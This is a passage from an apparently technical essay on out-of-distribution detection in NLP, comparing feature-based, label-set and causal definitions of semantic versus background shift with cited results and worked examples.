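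$$\{\bar y\}\cap\{y\}=\varnothing$$

In a non-semantic shift, the new data come from the same classes in a different form, such as a sketch of a dog instead of a photograph. Hsu and colleagues count both semantic and non-semantic shifts as out-of-distribution (OOD).

They tested the difference on DomainNet, a collection of images in 345 classes. It includes photographs, sketches, infographics and quick drawings of the same kinds of object. They trained a classifier on photographs from the first 173 classes (split A). Photographs from the other 172 classes (split B) differ from the training photographs only in class. Sketches from split A differ only in form, and sketches from split B differ in both.

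The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for four detectors that the group tuned without OOD data. ODIN is a variant of maximum softmax probability (MSP) that flattens the class probabilities and slightly alters each image before scoring it. The group's own method, DeConf-C, divides each class score by a second learned quantity.

| OOD images | Shift | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | DeConf-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
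| Photographs, B | Semantic | 75.1 | 69.9 | 53.6 | 69.8 |
| Sketches, A | Non-semantic | 75.5 | 80.7 | 59.5 | 84.5 |
| Sketches, B | Both | 81.8 | 85.7 | 60.4 | 89.1 |
| Infographics, A | Non-semantic | 79.6 | 82.7 | 81.5 | 89.0 |
| Infographics, B | Both | 82.1 | 85.3 | 80.9 | 90.9 |
| Quick drawings, A | Non-semantic | 78.8 | 96.4 | 67.4 | 96.9 |
| Quick drawings, B | Both | 80.5 | 96.9 | 66.1 | 97.4 |

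All four detectors did worst on photographs of unseen classes, and Hsu and colleagues conclude that semantic shift is the hardest kind to detect. MSP, however, did only 0.4 points worse on unseen classes than on sketches. The gap is much larger for ODIN and DeConf-C, which beat MSP on every non-semantic set but did worse than MSP on the purely semantic one. Their advantage over MSP therefore came from responding to the form of the image, not to new classes.

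With a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of the in-distribution (ID) photographs, even MSP flagged only 15.3 per cent of the photographs from split B, which contained the unseen classes. The size of the effect may depend on the choice of classes, since the group split them by index number and did not control how closely the unseen classes resembled the known ones.

Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, apply the same definition to text but mainly use a narrower version, in which a text is OOD only if its label $y$ is not in the training label set $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{train}}$. The film-review datasets SST-2 and IMDB are therefore not OOD to each other, because both contain positive and negative reviews. Arora and colleagues use the same two datasets as an example of background shift and score a detector higher for telling them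 apart, but under Zhou and colleagues' definition those detections would be false alarms.

Zhou and colleagues also count texts from irrelevant tasks as semantic shift, which Arora and colleagues exclude. In most of their experiments, the OOD texts came from a different task. They also ran a test in which they held out one class from a dataset and used it as the OOD data. The results below are AUROCs, in per cent, for a classifier of question types (TREC-10) and a classifier of newsgroup posts (20 Newsgroups):

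| Training data | Detector | OOD texts from other tasks | OOD texts from a held-out class |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-10 | MSP | 98.1 | 73.7 |
| TREC-10 | Mahalanobis | 99.0 | 75.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups | MSP | 94.6 | 76.4 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Mahalanobis | 98.3 | 77.2 |

Both columns use the label-set definition of semantic shift, but their AUROCs differ by about 18 to 24 points. Texts from other tasks usually differ in source, length and style as well as in class, and a detector may respond to any of these. Held-out classes come from the same source as the training data and may also be closer in meaning to the known classes, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from background alone.

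The definition assumes that each text has one true label, but a dataset may record only one of several labels that fit. For example, a newsgroup post praising a motorcycle may have a topic label that no sentiment classifier uses, but the post is also positive, so a sentiment classifier could label it correctly. Zhou and colleagues tried to avoid such cases by reading the label descriptions and inspecting samples by hand.

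The three NLI labels cover every possible relation between a premise and a hypothesis, so no sentence pair can belong to an unseen class. Zhou and colleagues therefore used NLI data only as OOD data for classifiers trained on other tasks.

*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) also defines semantic shift by the presence of unseen classes. If the training labels are $\{1,\dots,K\}$, the test labels are $\{1,\dots,K,K+1\}$, where $K+1$ stands for all new classes together. The survey cites Arora and colleagues for the distinction between semantic and non-semantic shift, but its definition excludes cases that they call semantic even though no new class is present.

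### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians describe changes in data with an older set of terms, which refer to parts of the joint distribution of inputs and labels:

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its label does not. In label shift, the label proportions change but the distribution of texts within each label does not. In concept shift, the same input gets a different label, or the probabilities of its possible labels change.

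| Change | Example | What changes | Feature definition | Label-set definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Book reviews replace film reviews | $p(x)$, not $p(y\mid x)$ | Background | Non-semantic |
| Label shift | Positive reviews rise from 50 to 80 per cent | $p(y)$, not $p(x\mid y)$ | Semantic | Non-semantic |
| Concept shift | A website starts counting three-star reviews as negative | $p(y\mid x)$; $p(x)$ may stay the same | No shift if $p(x)$ stays the same | Non-semantic |
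| Unseen class | Recipes arrive | A new label appears | Usually semantic | Semantic |

Researchers who use the label-set definition often equate non-semantic shift with covariate shift. *ClusterMine* (2025), a paper on images, does so explicitly and describes a covariate-shifted input as one that keeps its label while its appearance changes. This fits the book reviews, but covariate shift is not the same as background shift under the feature definition. Suppose every review is clearly positive or clearly negative, so that the text determines the label. An increase in positive reviews then changes $p(x)$ but not $p(y\mid x)$, so it is a covariate shift. Under the feature definition it is a semantic shift, because words of praise become more common.

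Unseen classes do not fit any of the three older terms well. If recipes never occurred in the training data, there was no earlier relation between recipes and labels to change. *COOkeD* (2025), also on images, describes semantic shift as a change in $P(Y)$ large enough for new classes to appear, which makes it an extreme kind of label shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes semantic shift, in which new classes appear, from label shift, which refers to changes such as reweighted classes or mislabelled data.

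Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, equate semantic shift with concept shift. They formally define it as a change in the relation between input and label from training to test data, $P^{tr}(Y\mid X)\neq P^{te}(Y\mid X)$. In the abstract, however, they attribute this shift to new classes, and one of their examples is a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs.

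The formula covers more cases than the example. When the website starts counting three-star reviews as negative, the relation between text and label changes, but no new label appears. If the texts themselves haven't changed, any score computed from the text alone has the same distribution before and after, so a detector using that score has an AUROC of 50 per cent. Under the formula, some cases therefore count as semantic shift even though no OOD detector that uses only the text could find them.

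*Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) uses "background shift" for any change within the known classes, in a setting where a new class appears at the same time. Its experiments create this shift in real data by splitting the known examples by what the paper calls "semantic attributes", so a change in semantic attributes can count as a background shift.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Text Meets Topology*, study linked texts, such as research papers that cite one another. They use "label shift" for classes withheld from training, which Zhou and colleagues would call semantic shift. They also produce OOD texts by replacing words with synonyms or antonyms and adding typos, and call these edits semantic transformations. One edit turns "recent advances" into "ancient advances". Most such edits would not change the correct label for a research-topic classifier,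 so they would be non-semantic under the label-set definition.

### Edited reviews and challenge sets

Film reviews edited to reverse their opinion fall into different categories under the feature and label-set definitions. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, collected such reviews to find out which parts of a text a sentiment classifier relies on. They left out the longest fifth of the IMDB reviews and sampled 2,500 of the rest, half positive and half negative. They then asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of each review while keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. In one review, a worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 to 8 out of 10.

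The edits can cause a classifier to fail. Kaushik and colleagues trained a small recurrent neural network on original reviews, and its accuracy fell from 79.3 per cent on originals to 55.7 per cent on edited reviews. A network trained on edited reviews did worse on originals, scoring 62.5 per cent on them and 89.1 per cent on edited reviews. The pretrained language model BERT was less affected.

Arora and colleagues use the edited reviews, which they call c-IMDB, as OOD data and classify them as semantic shift. This is wrong under the label-set definition, because every edited review is still positive or negative, so there is no unseen class. The choice is understandable, though, because the crowd workers changed the words the label depends on and left most others alone.

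The equations do not clearly support the choice either. If 50 positive reviews become negative and 50 negative reviews become positive, the collection still has 50 of each, and words of praise and blame could be as common overall as before. The pairing of opinions with films has certainly changed, so a review of a dull thriller may now be full of praise. The independence assumption rules out such a link between sentiment and the rest of the review, although such links are common in text.

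Arora and colleagues also tested seven artificial sets of NLI examples against MNLI as the ID data. One is HANS, which consists of sentences built from templates. In HANS, the premise and hypothesis share most of their words, but the hypothesis does not follow. The other six come from a "stress test" that alters MNLI examples by rule or generates new ones:

- *Negation* adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis.
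- *Word overlap* adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis.
- *Length mismatch* adds "and true is true" five times to the premise.
- *Spelling errors* misspells one word of the premise.
- *Antonym* replaces a word of the premise with its opposite to make a contradictory hypothesis.
- *Numerical reasoning* requires comparing quantities.

The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for the perplexity score (PPL), MSP and an "oracle". The oracle is a simple word-count classifier that the group trained on both ID and OOD texts to estimate how well a detector could do.

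| OOD set | PPL | MSP | Oracle | Type, according to Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c-IMDB | 53.5 | 63.7 | 77.5 | Semantic |
| Antonym | 4.5 | 55.3 | 97.3 | Semantic |
| Numerical reasoning | 27.5 | 75.8 | 99.7 | Semantic |
| HANS | 98.3 | 55.0 | 100.0 | Background |
| Word overlap | 42.4 | 61.7 | 99.8 | Background |
| Negation | 44.5 | 60.5 | 99.9 | Background |
| Spelling errors | 43.9 | 57.7 | 98.4 | Background |
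| Length mismatch | 19.6 | 51.6 | 100.0 | Background |

On ordinary dataset pairs, Arora and colleagues had found that PPL usually did better on background shifts and MSP on semantic ones. Here MSP beat PPL on seven of the eight sets, including four of the five background shifts. The oracle's results show that word counts alone are enough to recognise the seven NLI sets, but neither detector uses these counts well.

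What these results show also depends on the definition. Under Arora and colleagues' classification, the average AUROC on the three semantic sets is 28.5 per cent for PPL and 64.9 per cent for MSP. Under the label-set definition, all eight sets are non-semantic, so the experiment would provide no evidence about semantic shift. The averages across all eight are 41.8 per cent for PPL and 60.2 per cent for MSP.

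Arora and colleagues give three reasons for the failures, the first of which concerns MSP. A classifier may learn a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not in general. If sentence pairs that share many words are usually entailments in the training data, the classifier will tend to label a HANS example as entailment with high confidence. MSP scores an example as more familiar when the classifier is more confident, so its AUROC on HANS is only 55 per cent.

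This explanation is hard to reconcile with their own definitions. They call word overlap a "spurious semantic feature", but they class HANS, which is built around word overlap, as background shift. They might reply that overlap does not predict the label under the true distribution, which is what $p$ stands for in their equations. In that case, overlap is not a semantic feature at all. By their description, HANS contains no entailment examples, so its label proportions also differ from those in MNLI. Classing HANS as background shift therefore depends on their judgement that the templates are the most prominent change.

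The second reason is that some shifts are small. Suppose a sentence pair has 30 tokens with an average log-probability of −3. Adding four tokens with an average of −5 lowers the overall average only to −3.24, which could be well within the range of ordinary sentence pairs. A change this small would give an AUROC close to 50 per cent. The AUROC was 44.5 per cent on the negation set and 42.4 on the word-overlap set, so the altered texts looked slightly more familiar than the ordinary ones, and the size of the change can't be the only cause.

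Repetition, the third reason, can push the score in that direction because repeated phrases are easy for language models to predict. In the same example, suppose the phrase appears five times and the 16 tokens in the repeats have an average log-probability of −0.5. The overall average rises to −2.36 and the PPL score rises from 0.050 to 0.094, so the text looks more familiar than it did before the alteration. In the antonym set, the hypothesis repeats most of the premise, and PPL ranked an OOD text as less familiar than an ID text in only 4.5 per cent of pairs. Arora and colleagues point out that an attacker could use repetition to get past a detector based on a language model.

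None of the three reasons explains the result for spelling errors. A misspelled word should make a text less predictable and so raise PPL's AUROC above 50 per cent, but it was 43.9. The altered and unaltered examples may differ in some other way.

Even the oracle scored only 77.5 per cent on the edited film reviews. Part of its success may come from length, because Kaushik and colleagues had left out the longest reviews. PPL had a further disadvantage because Kaushik and colleagues took their original reviews from IMDB's training data, which Arora and colleagues used to fine-tune their models. Unless Arora and colleagues removed those reviews first, the language model had already been trained on most of the wording of the texts that PPL was supposed to flag as unfamiliar.

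### Six texts under three definitions

The next table applies the three definitions to the texts sent to the film-review classifier and to two of the challenge sets. One column compares the in-distribution model with a reference model of general English. In that column, "semantic" means that the in-distribution model loses much of its usual advantage over the reference model, and the entries are expectations, not measurements. Strictly, the feature definition applies to collections of texts, so each entry in its column assumes many similar texts.

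| Text | Reference-model definition | Feature definition | Label-set definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book review | Semantic: "novel" and "pages" are less typical of film reviews than of general English | Background: the words of praise and blame still apply | Background: positive or negative still fits |
| Review in the style of a tweet | Semantic: general English predicts "ngl" and hashtags better | Mainly background, although "slaps" is a new word of praise | Background: positive still fits |
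| Film review with no opinion | No shift: its words are typical of film reviews | Semantic: words of praise and blame are missing | Semantic: neither label fits |
| Recipe | Semantic: its words are not typical of film reviews | Semantic, or excluded as task shift | Semantic: neither label fits |
| Film review edited to reverse its opinion | Little or no shift: the new words are also typical of film reviews | Semantic according to Arora and colleagues, but doubtful by their equations | Background: positive or negative still fits |
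| NLI pair with "and false is not true" added | Probably background: the phrase is unusual under both models | Background according to Arora and colleagues, but semantic by their equations if "not" is more common under one label | Background: the three NLI labels cover every pair |

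## Why topic, style and label overlap in text

Arora and colleagues divide features strictly into background and semantic groups, a division they describe as a simplifying assumption. In real text, the same word or stylistic habit can belong to either group, depending on the task, the dataset and the surrounding words.

### One sentence, two tasks

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses restaurant sentences such as "The pizza turned out to be crispy and delicious." Each sentence has one label for its sentiment (here, positive) and another for its topic (pizza). In his model, "the pizza" alone determines the topic label, and the rest of the sentence alone determines the sentiment label. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" is therefore a background change for a sentiment classifier and a semantic change for a topic classifier. Replacing "crispy and delicious" with "cold and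 greasy" is the reverse.

Similarly, moving from film reviews to book reviews is a background shift if the label is sentiment and a semantic shift if the label is product category. Sentiment can also be background. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) used Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. One experiment trained a classifier to predict whether a product was tagged "Clothing", and they treated the review's sentiment as something the classifier should ignore. A run of angry reviews would be a background shift for that classifier.

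The background of a text depends on the task, so annotators cannot mark it once and reuse the result for every classifier. When one model serves several tasks, the background differs for each task.

### When style predicts the topic

Even when the task is fixed, a feature that seems irrelevant to the label may still predict it. Suppose a classifier is trained on equal numbers of sports and politics stories from newspapers to tell the two apart. Tabloid style, with short sentences and punning headlines, accounts for 80 per cent of the sports stories but only 20 per cent of the politics stories. The rest are in the plainer style of a broadsheet.

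Tabloid style is then four times as common in sport as in politics. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so tabloid style is worth 1.39 nats of evidence for sport (a nat is the unit of evidence when the logarithm is natural). Broadsheet style is worth the same amount for politics. If style and content are independent among stories on the same topic, the two kinds of evidence add up:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{politics}\mid x)}{p(\text{sport}\mid x)}=\log\frac{p(\text{content}\mid\text{politics})}{p(\text{content}\mid\text{sport})}+\log\frac{p(\text{style}\mid\text{politics})}{p(\text{style}\mid\text{sport})}$$

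Consider a politics story whose content provides 1.5 nats of evidence for politics:

| Version of the story | Content | Style | Total | Probability of politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadsheet style | 1.5 | +1.39 | 2.89 | 0.95 |
| Tabloid style | 1.5 | −1.39 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Style ignored | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.82 |

All three rows have the same content, but changing the style takes the classifier from near certainty to little better than chance.

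Tabloid style occurs in 80 per cent of sports stories but 50 per cent of all stories, so it depends on the label and is semantic under the feature definition. If the classifier later receives only tabloid stories, half on each topic, the shift is semantic under that definition. It is non-semantic under the label-set definition because both topics are familiar.

The correlation may exist in the true distribution, which Arora and colleagues' equations refer to, rather than being an accident of the training data. If tabloids really do print more sport than broadsheets, a larger sample would not remove it.

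A feature also has to be exactly as common under every label to count as background. If tabloid style occurred in 51 per cent of sports stories and 49 per cent of politics stories, it would still be semantic, although it would shift the log-odds by only 0.04.

Arora and colleagues discuss a similar real case. Some versions of CivilComments, a dataset for recognising toxic online comments, record whether each comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims. Arora and colleagues treat these mentions as the comment's domain, and therefore as background. They also warn that a classifier may call a comment toxic merely because it mentions one of the groups. A classifier could learn to do this if such mentions were more common in toxic training comments, but the mentions would then be semantic under the feature definition.

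### Praise in one domain, criticism in another

A change of domain can also alter what a word implies about the label. In *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?* (2002), Turney gives the example of "unpredictable", which is probably a complaint in "unpredictable steering" but may be praise in "unpredictable plot". (A later paper, *Measuring Praise and Criticism*, describes the film phrase more cautiously as "positive (or neutral)".)

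Turney built a sentiment classifier that needed no labelled reviews. It picked out two-word phrases containing an adjective or adverb, and used a search engine to count how often each phrase appeared near "excellent" and near "poor" on the web. The difference, adjusted for how common the two reference words were, gave each phrase a positive or negative score, and the classifier averaged these scores over a review. Turney used pairs of words instead of single adjectives because the sentiment of an adjective like "unpredictable" can depend on the word it describes.

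The second word did not always provide enough context. On 410 Epinions reviews, the classifier was right for 84 per cent of car reviews, 80 per cent of bank reviews, 71 per cent of travel reviews and 66 per cent of film reviews. One five-star review of *The Matrix* praised a character for seeming "even more evil", and the phrase "more evil" scored −4.4. Turney suggests that good films often contain unpleasant events, whereas a car with good parts is usually a good car. The film reviews covered only *The Matrix* and *Pearl Harbor*, both violent films, so the gap in accuracy may be smaller for films in general.

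Background and semantic features do not vary independently in text. Moving from film reviews to car reviews should be a background shift for a sentiment classifier, but it can also alter semantic features. For example, "unpredictable" might occur in 2 per cent of positive film reviews and 0.5 per cent of negative ones, with the figures reversed for car reviews. The word would then provide 1.39 nats of evidence for a positive label in film reviews and 1.39 nats against it in car reviews.

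Whether this counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on how much of the text the classifier uses. "Unpredictable steering" is a complaint wherever it appears, so for a classifier that uses the full phrase, only the frequency of the phrase changes between domains, which is covariate shift. For a classifier that considers one word at a time, the relation between "unpredictable" and the label reverses, which is concept shift.

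Modern language models take context into account, but they still compress a text into an embedding, which may leave out information. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) study the consequences in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*. A model's errors may have the same relation to the text and relevant facts outside it, such as who wrote it, in two domains, but a different relation to the embedding in each. Giving more weight to training texts whose embeddings resemble those in the new domain, a common remedy, can't correct for information that the embeddings lack.

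Lin and colleagues derive an upper bound on the resulting mistake in estimating the model's performance in the new domain. The bound is a product of several factors. One measures how much the omitted information helps to predict the model's errors, and another measures how much it adds to the difference between the two domains. If either is zero, the omission does no harm. Both would be large for an embedding that recorded "unpredictable" but not whether it described a plot or a car's steering. Developers can't calculate these factors without the missing information, so they must assume a plausible range.

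### What unlabelled text leaves open

Data alone can't guarantee that a model will discover style and content without labels, however much text it has, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A representation is disentangled if each underlying factor of the data, such as the colour of an object in a picture, affects only its own part of the representation.

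Their theorem concerns two or more factors $z=(z_1,\dots,z_d)$ that vary independently, so that their joint density is a product:

$$p(z)=\prod_{i=1}^{d}p(z_i)$$

For any such factors $z$, infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ give $f(z)$ exactly the same distribution as $z$, even though each component of $f(z)$ depends on every component of $z$ almost everywhere.

Suppose, for example, that $z_1$ is the sentiment of a review and $z_2$ its formality, and that both follow independent normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Define two new factors:

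$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The variables $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent and have the same normal distributions as sentiment and formality. A high $u_1$ means positive and formal, and a high $u_2$ means positive and informal. Any process that generates reviews from sentiment and formality can be rewritten to start from $u_1$ and $u_2$ and still produce every review with the same probability. A collection of reviews, however large, therefore provides no evidence about which pair is the right one.

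Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels.

The theorem covers only factors that are independent and have a density, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors. It also concerns arbitrary ways of generating data, and they stress that real data may have structure that a method with suitable assumptions could exploit. The theorem does not rule out separating style from content with additional information, such as labels or pairs of texts that differ only in style. The likelihood ratio also relies on additional information, because someone has to choose the reference model.

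Labels resolve only some of the ambiguity in the two factors above. If the sentiment label depends only on $z_1$, then $u_1$ and $u_2$ both correlate with it, so neither can be a background feature. But let $w$ equal $z_2$ when $z_1$ is positive and $-z_2$ when it is negative, so that $w$ measures formality in positive reviews and informality in negative ones. Then $w$ has the same normal distribution whatever the sentiment, so it meets every condition for a background feature, just as formality does.

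### Whether a single word should predict the label

If most words correlate at least slightly with the label, a stricter test might separate legitimate correlations from accidental ones. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that none are legitimate in tasks that require an understanding of language. With two labels, every word $x_i$ should satisfy

$$p(y\mid x_i)=0.5$$

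They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem, and any departure from it in a dataset an artefact. Even "amazing" is an artefact in film reviews. A competent reader knows that the word can follow "not" or be sarcastic, so would not judge a review by it alone.

Gardner and colleagues model the origin of artefacts as a biased selection. A person draws texts from a collection with no artefacts but rejects some of those in which a particular word occurs with a negative label. If the probability of rejection is $r$, the share of the word's remaining occurrences that have a positive label is

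$$p(y=1\mid x_i)=\frac{1}{2-r}$$

At $r=0.75$, 80 per cent of the texts containing "amazing" are positive. Collecting more texts in the same way leaves this figure unchanged and makes smaller biases detectable. The group's test compares the observed share $\hat p$ with the share $p_0$ expected without bias, over $n$ occurrences:

$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

With two labels and a cut-off of $z=5$, a word that occurs 100 times is an artefact if 75 per cent of its occurrences share a label. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, 52.5 per cent is enough.

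In the test on the inference dataset SNLI, the ordinary words "to" and "for" had the strongest evidence of a link to the neutral label, and "there" had the strongest evidence of a link to entailment. Gardner and colleagues then gave trained models single words as input. On SNLI, the models gave a label an average probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words with strong evidence of a link to it than for words with weak evidence. On RTE, the difference was only 2 points.

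The feature definition would make "to" and "for" semantic in SNLI as it was collected. In a perfect competency problem, it would make every individual word background, including "amazing", and only combinations of words would be semantic. Neither result is close to the ordinary meaning of the terms. Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on "amazing" is useful if the aim is only to classify film reviews accurately. They object that a model can do this without understanding how people express opinions.

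### The pizza and the negation

Eisenstein replies that two words can correlate equally well with the label but differ in whether replacing them changes it. In "The pizza was amazing," both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive sentiment. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

Suppose 40 per cent of the sentences in a collection praise pizza, 40 per cent criticise sushi, 10 per cent criticise pizza and 10 per cent praise sushi. Then 80 per cent of the pizza sentences are positive, although the choice of dish has no effect on the sentiment. Among reviewers who prefer sushi, the correlation would be reversed. Eisenstein expects the frequencies of words and constructions to vary more between domains than word meanings do, so a classifier that relies on "pizza" is more likely to fail in a new domain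 than one that relies on "amazing". "Unpredictable" is a harder case because it keeps its meaning but can be good or bad depending on what it describes.

The opposite case is also possible, in which a word has a large effect on the label but doesn't correlate with it. The sentences below follow Eisenstein's model, with a fifth of the sentences negated under each label:

| Sentence | Sentiment | Share of sentences |
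|---|---|---|
| The pizza is delicious. | Positive | 40% |
| The pizza is disappointing. | Negative | 40% |
| The pizza isn't disappointing. | Positive | 10% |
| The pizza isn't delicious. | Negative | 10% |

Negation occurs in 20 per cent of both positive and negative sentences, so it is independent of the label. It is also independent of the adjective, since "delicious" and "disappointing" each occur in half of the sentences with negation and half of those without. The adjective depends on the label, since "delicious" appears in 80 per cent of positive sentences and 20 per cent of negative ones. All of Arora and colleagues' conditions therefore hold, with the adjective as the semantic feature and negation as a background feature, even though adding or removing the negation always reverses the sentiment.

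This is a more serious problem than the tabloid example because the definition treats something that determines the label as background. Requiring background and semantic features to be independent among texts with the same label would exclude this case, since every negated positive sentence contains "disappointing" and no other positive sentence does. But that condition would also exclude many real texts, in which style and content are correlated.

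Eisenstein concludes that defining spurious correlation requires knowledge of the subject as well as statistics. Someone who knows about films can say that actors' names shouldn't determine a review's sentiment, even if reviews of some actors' films are mostly favourable.

### Changes that should leave the label alone

Veitch and colleagues turn this kind of knowledge into a formal requirement. They write $Z$ for something that should not affect the prediction, such as the style of a news story, and $X(z)$ for the text as it would have been if $Z$ had had the value $z$. A predictor $f$ is *counterfactually invariant* to $Z$ if, for all values $z$ and $z'$,

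$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))$$

This suggests a different test for background, in which we change a feature and check whether the correct label changes. Rewriting a politics story in tabloid style leaves it a politics story, so tabloid style is background again, even though it correlates with the label. A style-invariant classifier would give both versions a probability of 0.82. It would lose some accuracy on the original newspapers but would give the same answer if a tabloid began to cover more politics.

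The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests of this kind from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should reverse the label. The edited film reviews that Kaushik and colleagues collected are a sensitivity test.

Developers seldom have two versions of every text, so they can't check invariance directly. Veitch and colleagues derive statistical conditions that an invariant predictor must satisfy in ordinary data. The right condition depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. When readers vote on whether a review was helpful, the text causes the label. In this case, the predictions should be independent of $Z$ overall if the link between $Z$ and the label comes only from a shared cause. When a reviewer has a star rating in mind and writes a text to explain it, the label causes the text, and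 the predictions should be independent of $Z$ among texts with the same label.

For the newspapers, the topic normally comes first and the reporter writes about it, so the label causes the text. Suppose a classifier ignores style completely and assigns "politics" to 90 per cent of politics stories and 10 per cent of sports stories. Only a fifth of tabloid stories are about politics, so it assigns "politics" to 26 per cent of them:

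$$0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.1=0.26$$

The figure for broadsheet stories is 74 per cent. The classifier ignores style, but its predictions still correlate with style because style correlates with topic. Within any one topic, the correlation disappears. A developer who forced the two percentages to be equal would damage a classifier that already behaved correctly.

Veitch and colleagues tested this on the Amazon reviews. In this experiment, the label is the star rating, and it causes the text. They changed the spelling of "the" and "a" in some reviews, for example to "thexxxxx" for "the", so that the spelling correlated with the rating. They then swapped the spellings and counted how often the predicted rating changed. Training with a penalty for dependence within each label reduced the changes to 1.4 per cent of reviews, compared with 2.8 per cent at best with a penalty for overall dependence.

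In another experiment, the classifier predicted helpfulness votes and was supposed to ignore sentiment. The group set the vote threshold so that only 30 per cent of the positive reviews in the training data counted as helpful. An ordinary classifier learned to use this link between sentiment and helpfulness, and did worse than chance on test data where the figure was 80 per cent. Classifiers trained with the appropriate penalty did much better on that test data but lost some accuracy on data like the training set.

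The causal account therefore handles the tabloid example better than the feature definition does, but it requires someone to specify $Z$ and the direction of causation, and neither is always obvious. Veitch and colleagues describe a classifier that predicts films' star ratings and changes its prediction when a romantic actor's name replaces a comedy actor's. They say it depends on the application whether using genre this way is reasonable.

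### Irrelevant words and necessary words

Some features that researchers call spurious are necessary to determine the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compares a director's name in a film review with the word "not" in an inference task. "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" is positive whoever the director is. But the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise that a difference "compounds to a hefty sum over time", and removing "not" would remove the contradiction.

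They describe the difference with two probabilities. The probability of necessity (PN) applies to texts that have the feature $x_i$ and the label $y$. It is the chance that the label would change if something else that fits the context replaced the feature:

$$\text{PN}=P\big(L_{\text{replaced}}\neq y\mid \text{feature present, original label }y,\text{ context }c\big)$$

Here the context $c$ is the rest of the text, and $L$ is the correct label after the change named in the subscript. The probability of sufficiency (PS) applies to texts that have neither the feature nor the label, and is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label:

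$$\text{PS}=P\big(L_{\text{added}}=y\mid \text{feature absent, original label not }y,\text{ context }c\big)$$

PN and PS are then averaged over contexts. The director's name has a low PN and a low PS, so Joshi and colleagues call it irrelevant. "Not" has a high PN and a low PS, which makes it necessary but insufficient. A good classifier should ignore the director's name but use "not" together with the words around it.

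This changes how to interpret one of Veitch and colleagues' results. They applied their method to MNLI, with $Z$ recording whether the second sentence contained a negation word, and it improved accuracy on the combinations of label and negation where the classifier had been weakest. But a classifier that was invariant to negation would often be wrong. The method can still improve accuracy because a perfectly accurate classifier, which must use negation, also makes predictions that are independent of negation within each label.

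Joshi and colleagues also count word overlap between premise and hypothesis as a necessary feature. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor." Replacing a shared word usually breaks the entailment, as in "The teacher paid the doctor," unless the new word is a synonym. This is another reason to doubt that HANS, the challenge set built around overlap, is a clear case of background shift.

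HANS also contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors." To find out how much these matter, Joshi and colleagues trained models on MNLI and tested them on non-entailment examples with high word overlap from both datasets. The language model RoBERTa-large was right on 56.2 per cent of the HANS examples and 93.6 per cent of the MNLI examples. Much of the difficulty of HANS therefore seems to come from something other than word overlap.

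In a further experiment, the group added two exclamation marks to some MNLI examples, mostly ones labelled neutral. They then repeatedly removed the directions in the embedding from which a simple classifier could recover a chosen feature. Removing the exclamation marks had little effect on accuracy, but removing word overlap led to a large drop on examples where overlap and label did not follow the usual pattern. Removing background from embeddings therefore seems to do little harm when the feature removed is irrelevant to the label, but removing a necessary feature also removes part of what determines the label.

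The table compares the feature definition with the causal test on examples of each combination:

| Feature | Predicts the label by itself? | Would changing it change the correct label? | Feature definition | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabloid style, for topic | Yes | No | Semantic | Background |
| "Amazing", for sentiment | Yes | Often | Semantic | Semantic |
| "Isn't", in the pizza sentences | No | Yes | Background | Semantic |
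| Exclamation marks equally common under every label | No | No | Background | Background |

Joshi and colleagues point out that PN depends on the context, so even the causal test doesn't sort words into two fixed lists. If the premise is "The woman was happy", the hypothesis "The woman angrily remarked 'This will not work!'" contradicts it with or without "not". The word "not" is also irrelevant in the stress test that adds "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, although it is necessary in many ordinary examples.

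### Topic and genre measured separately

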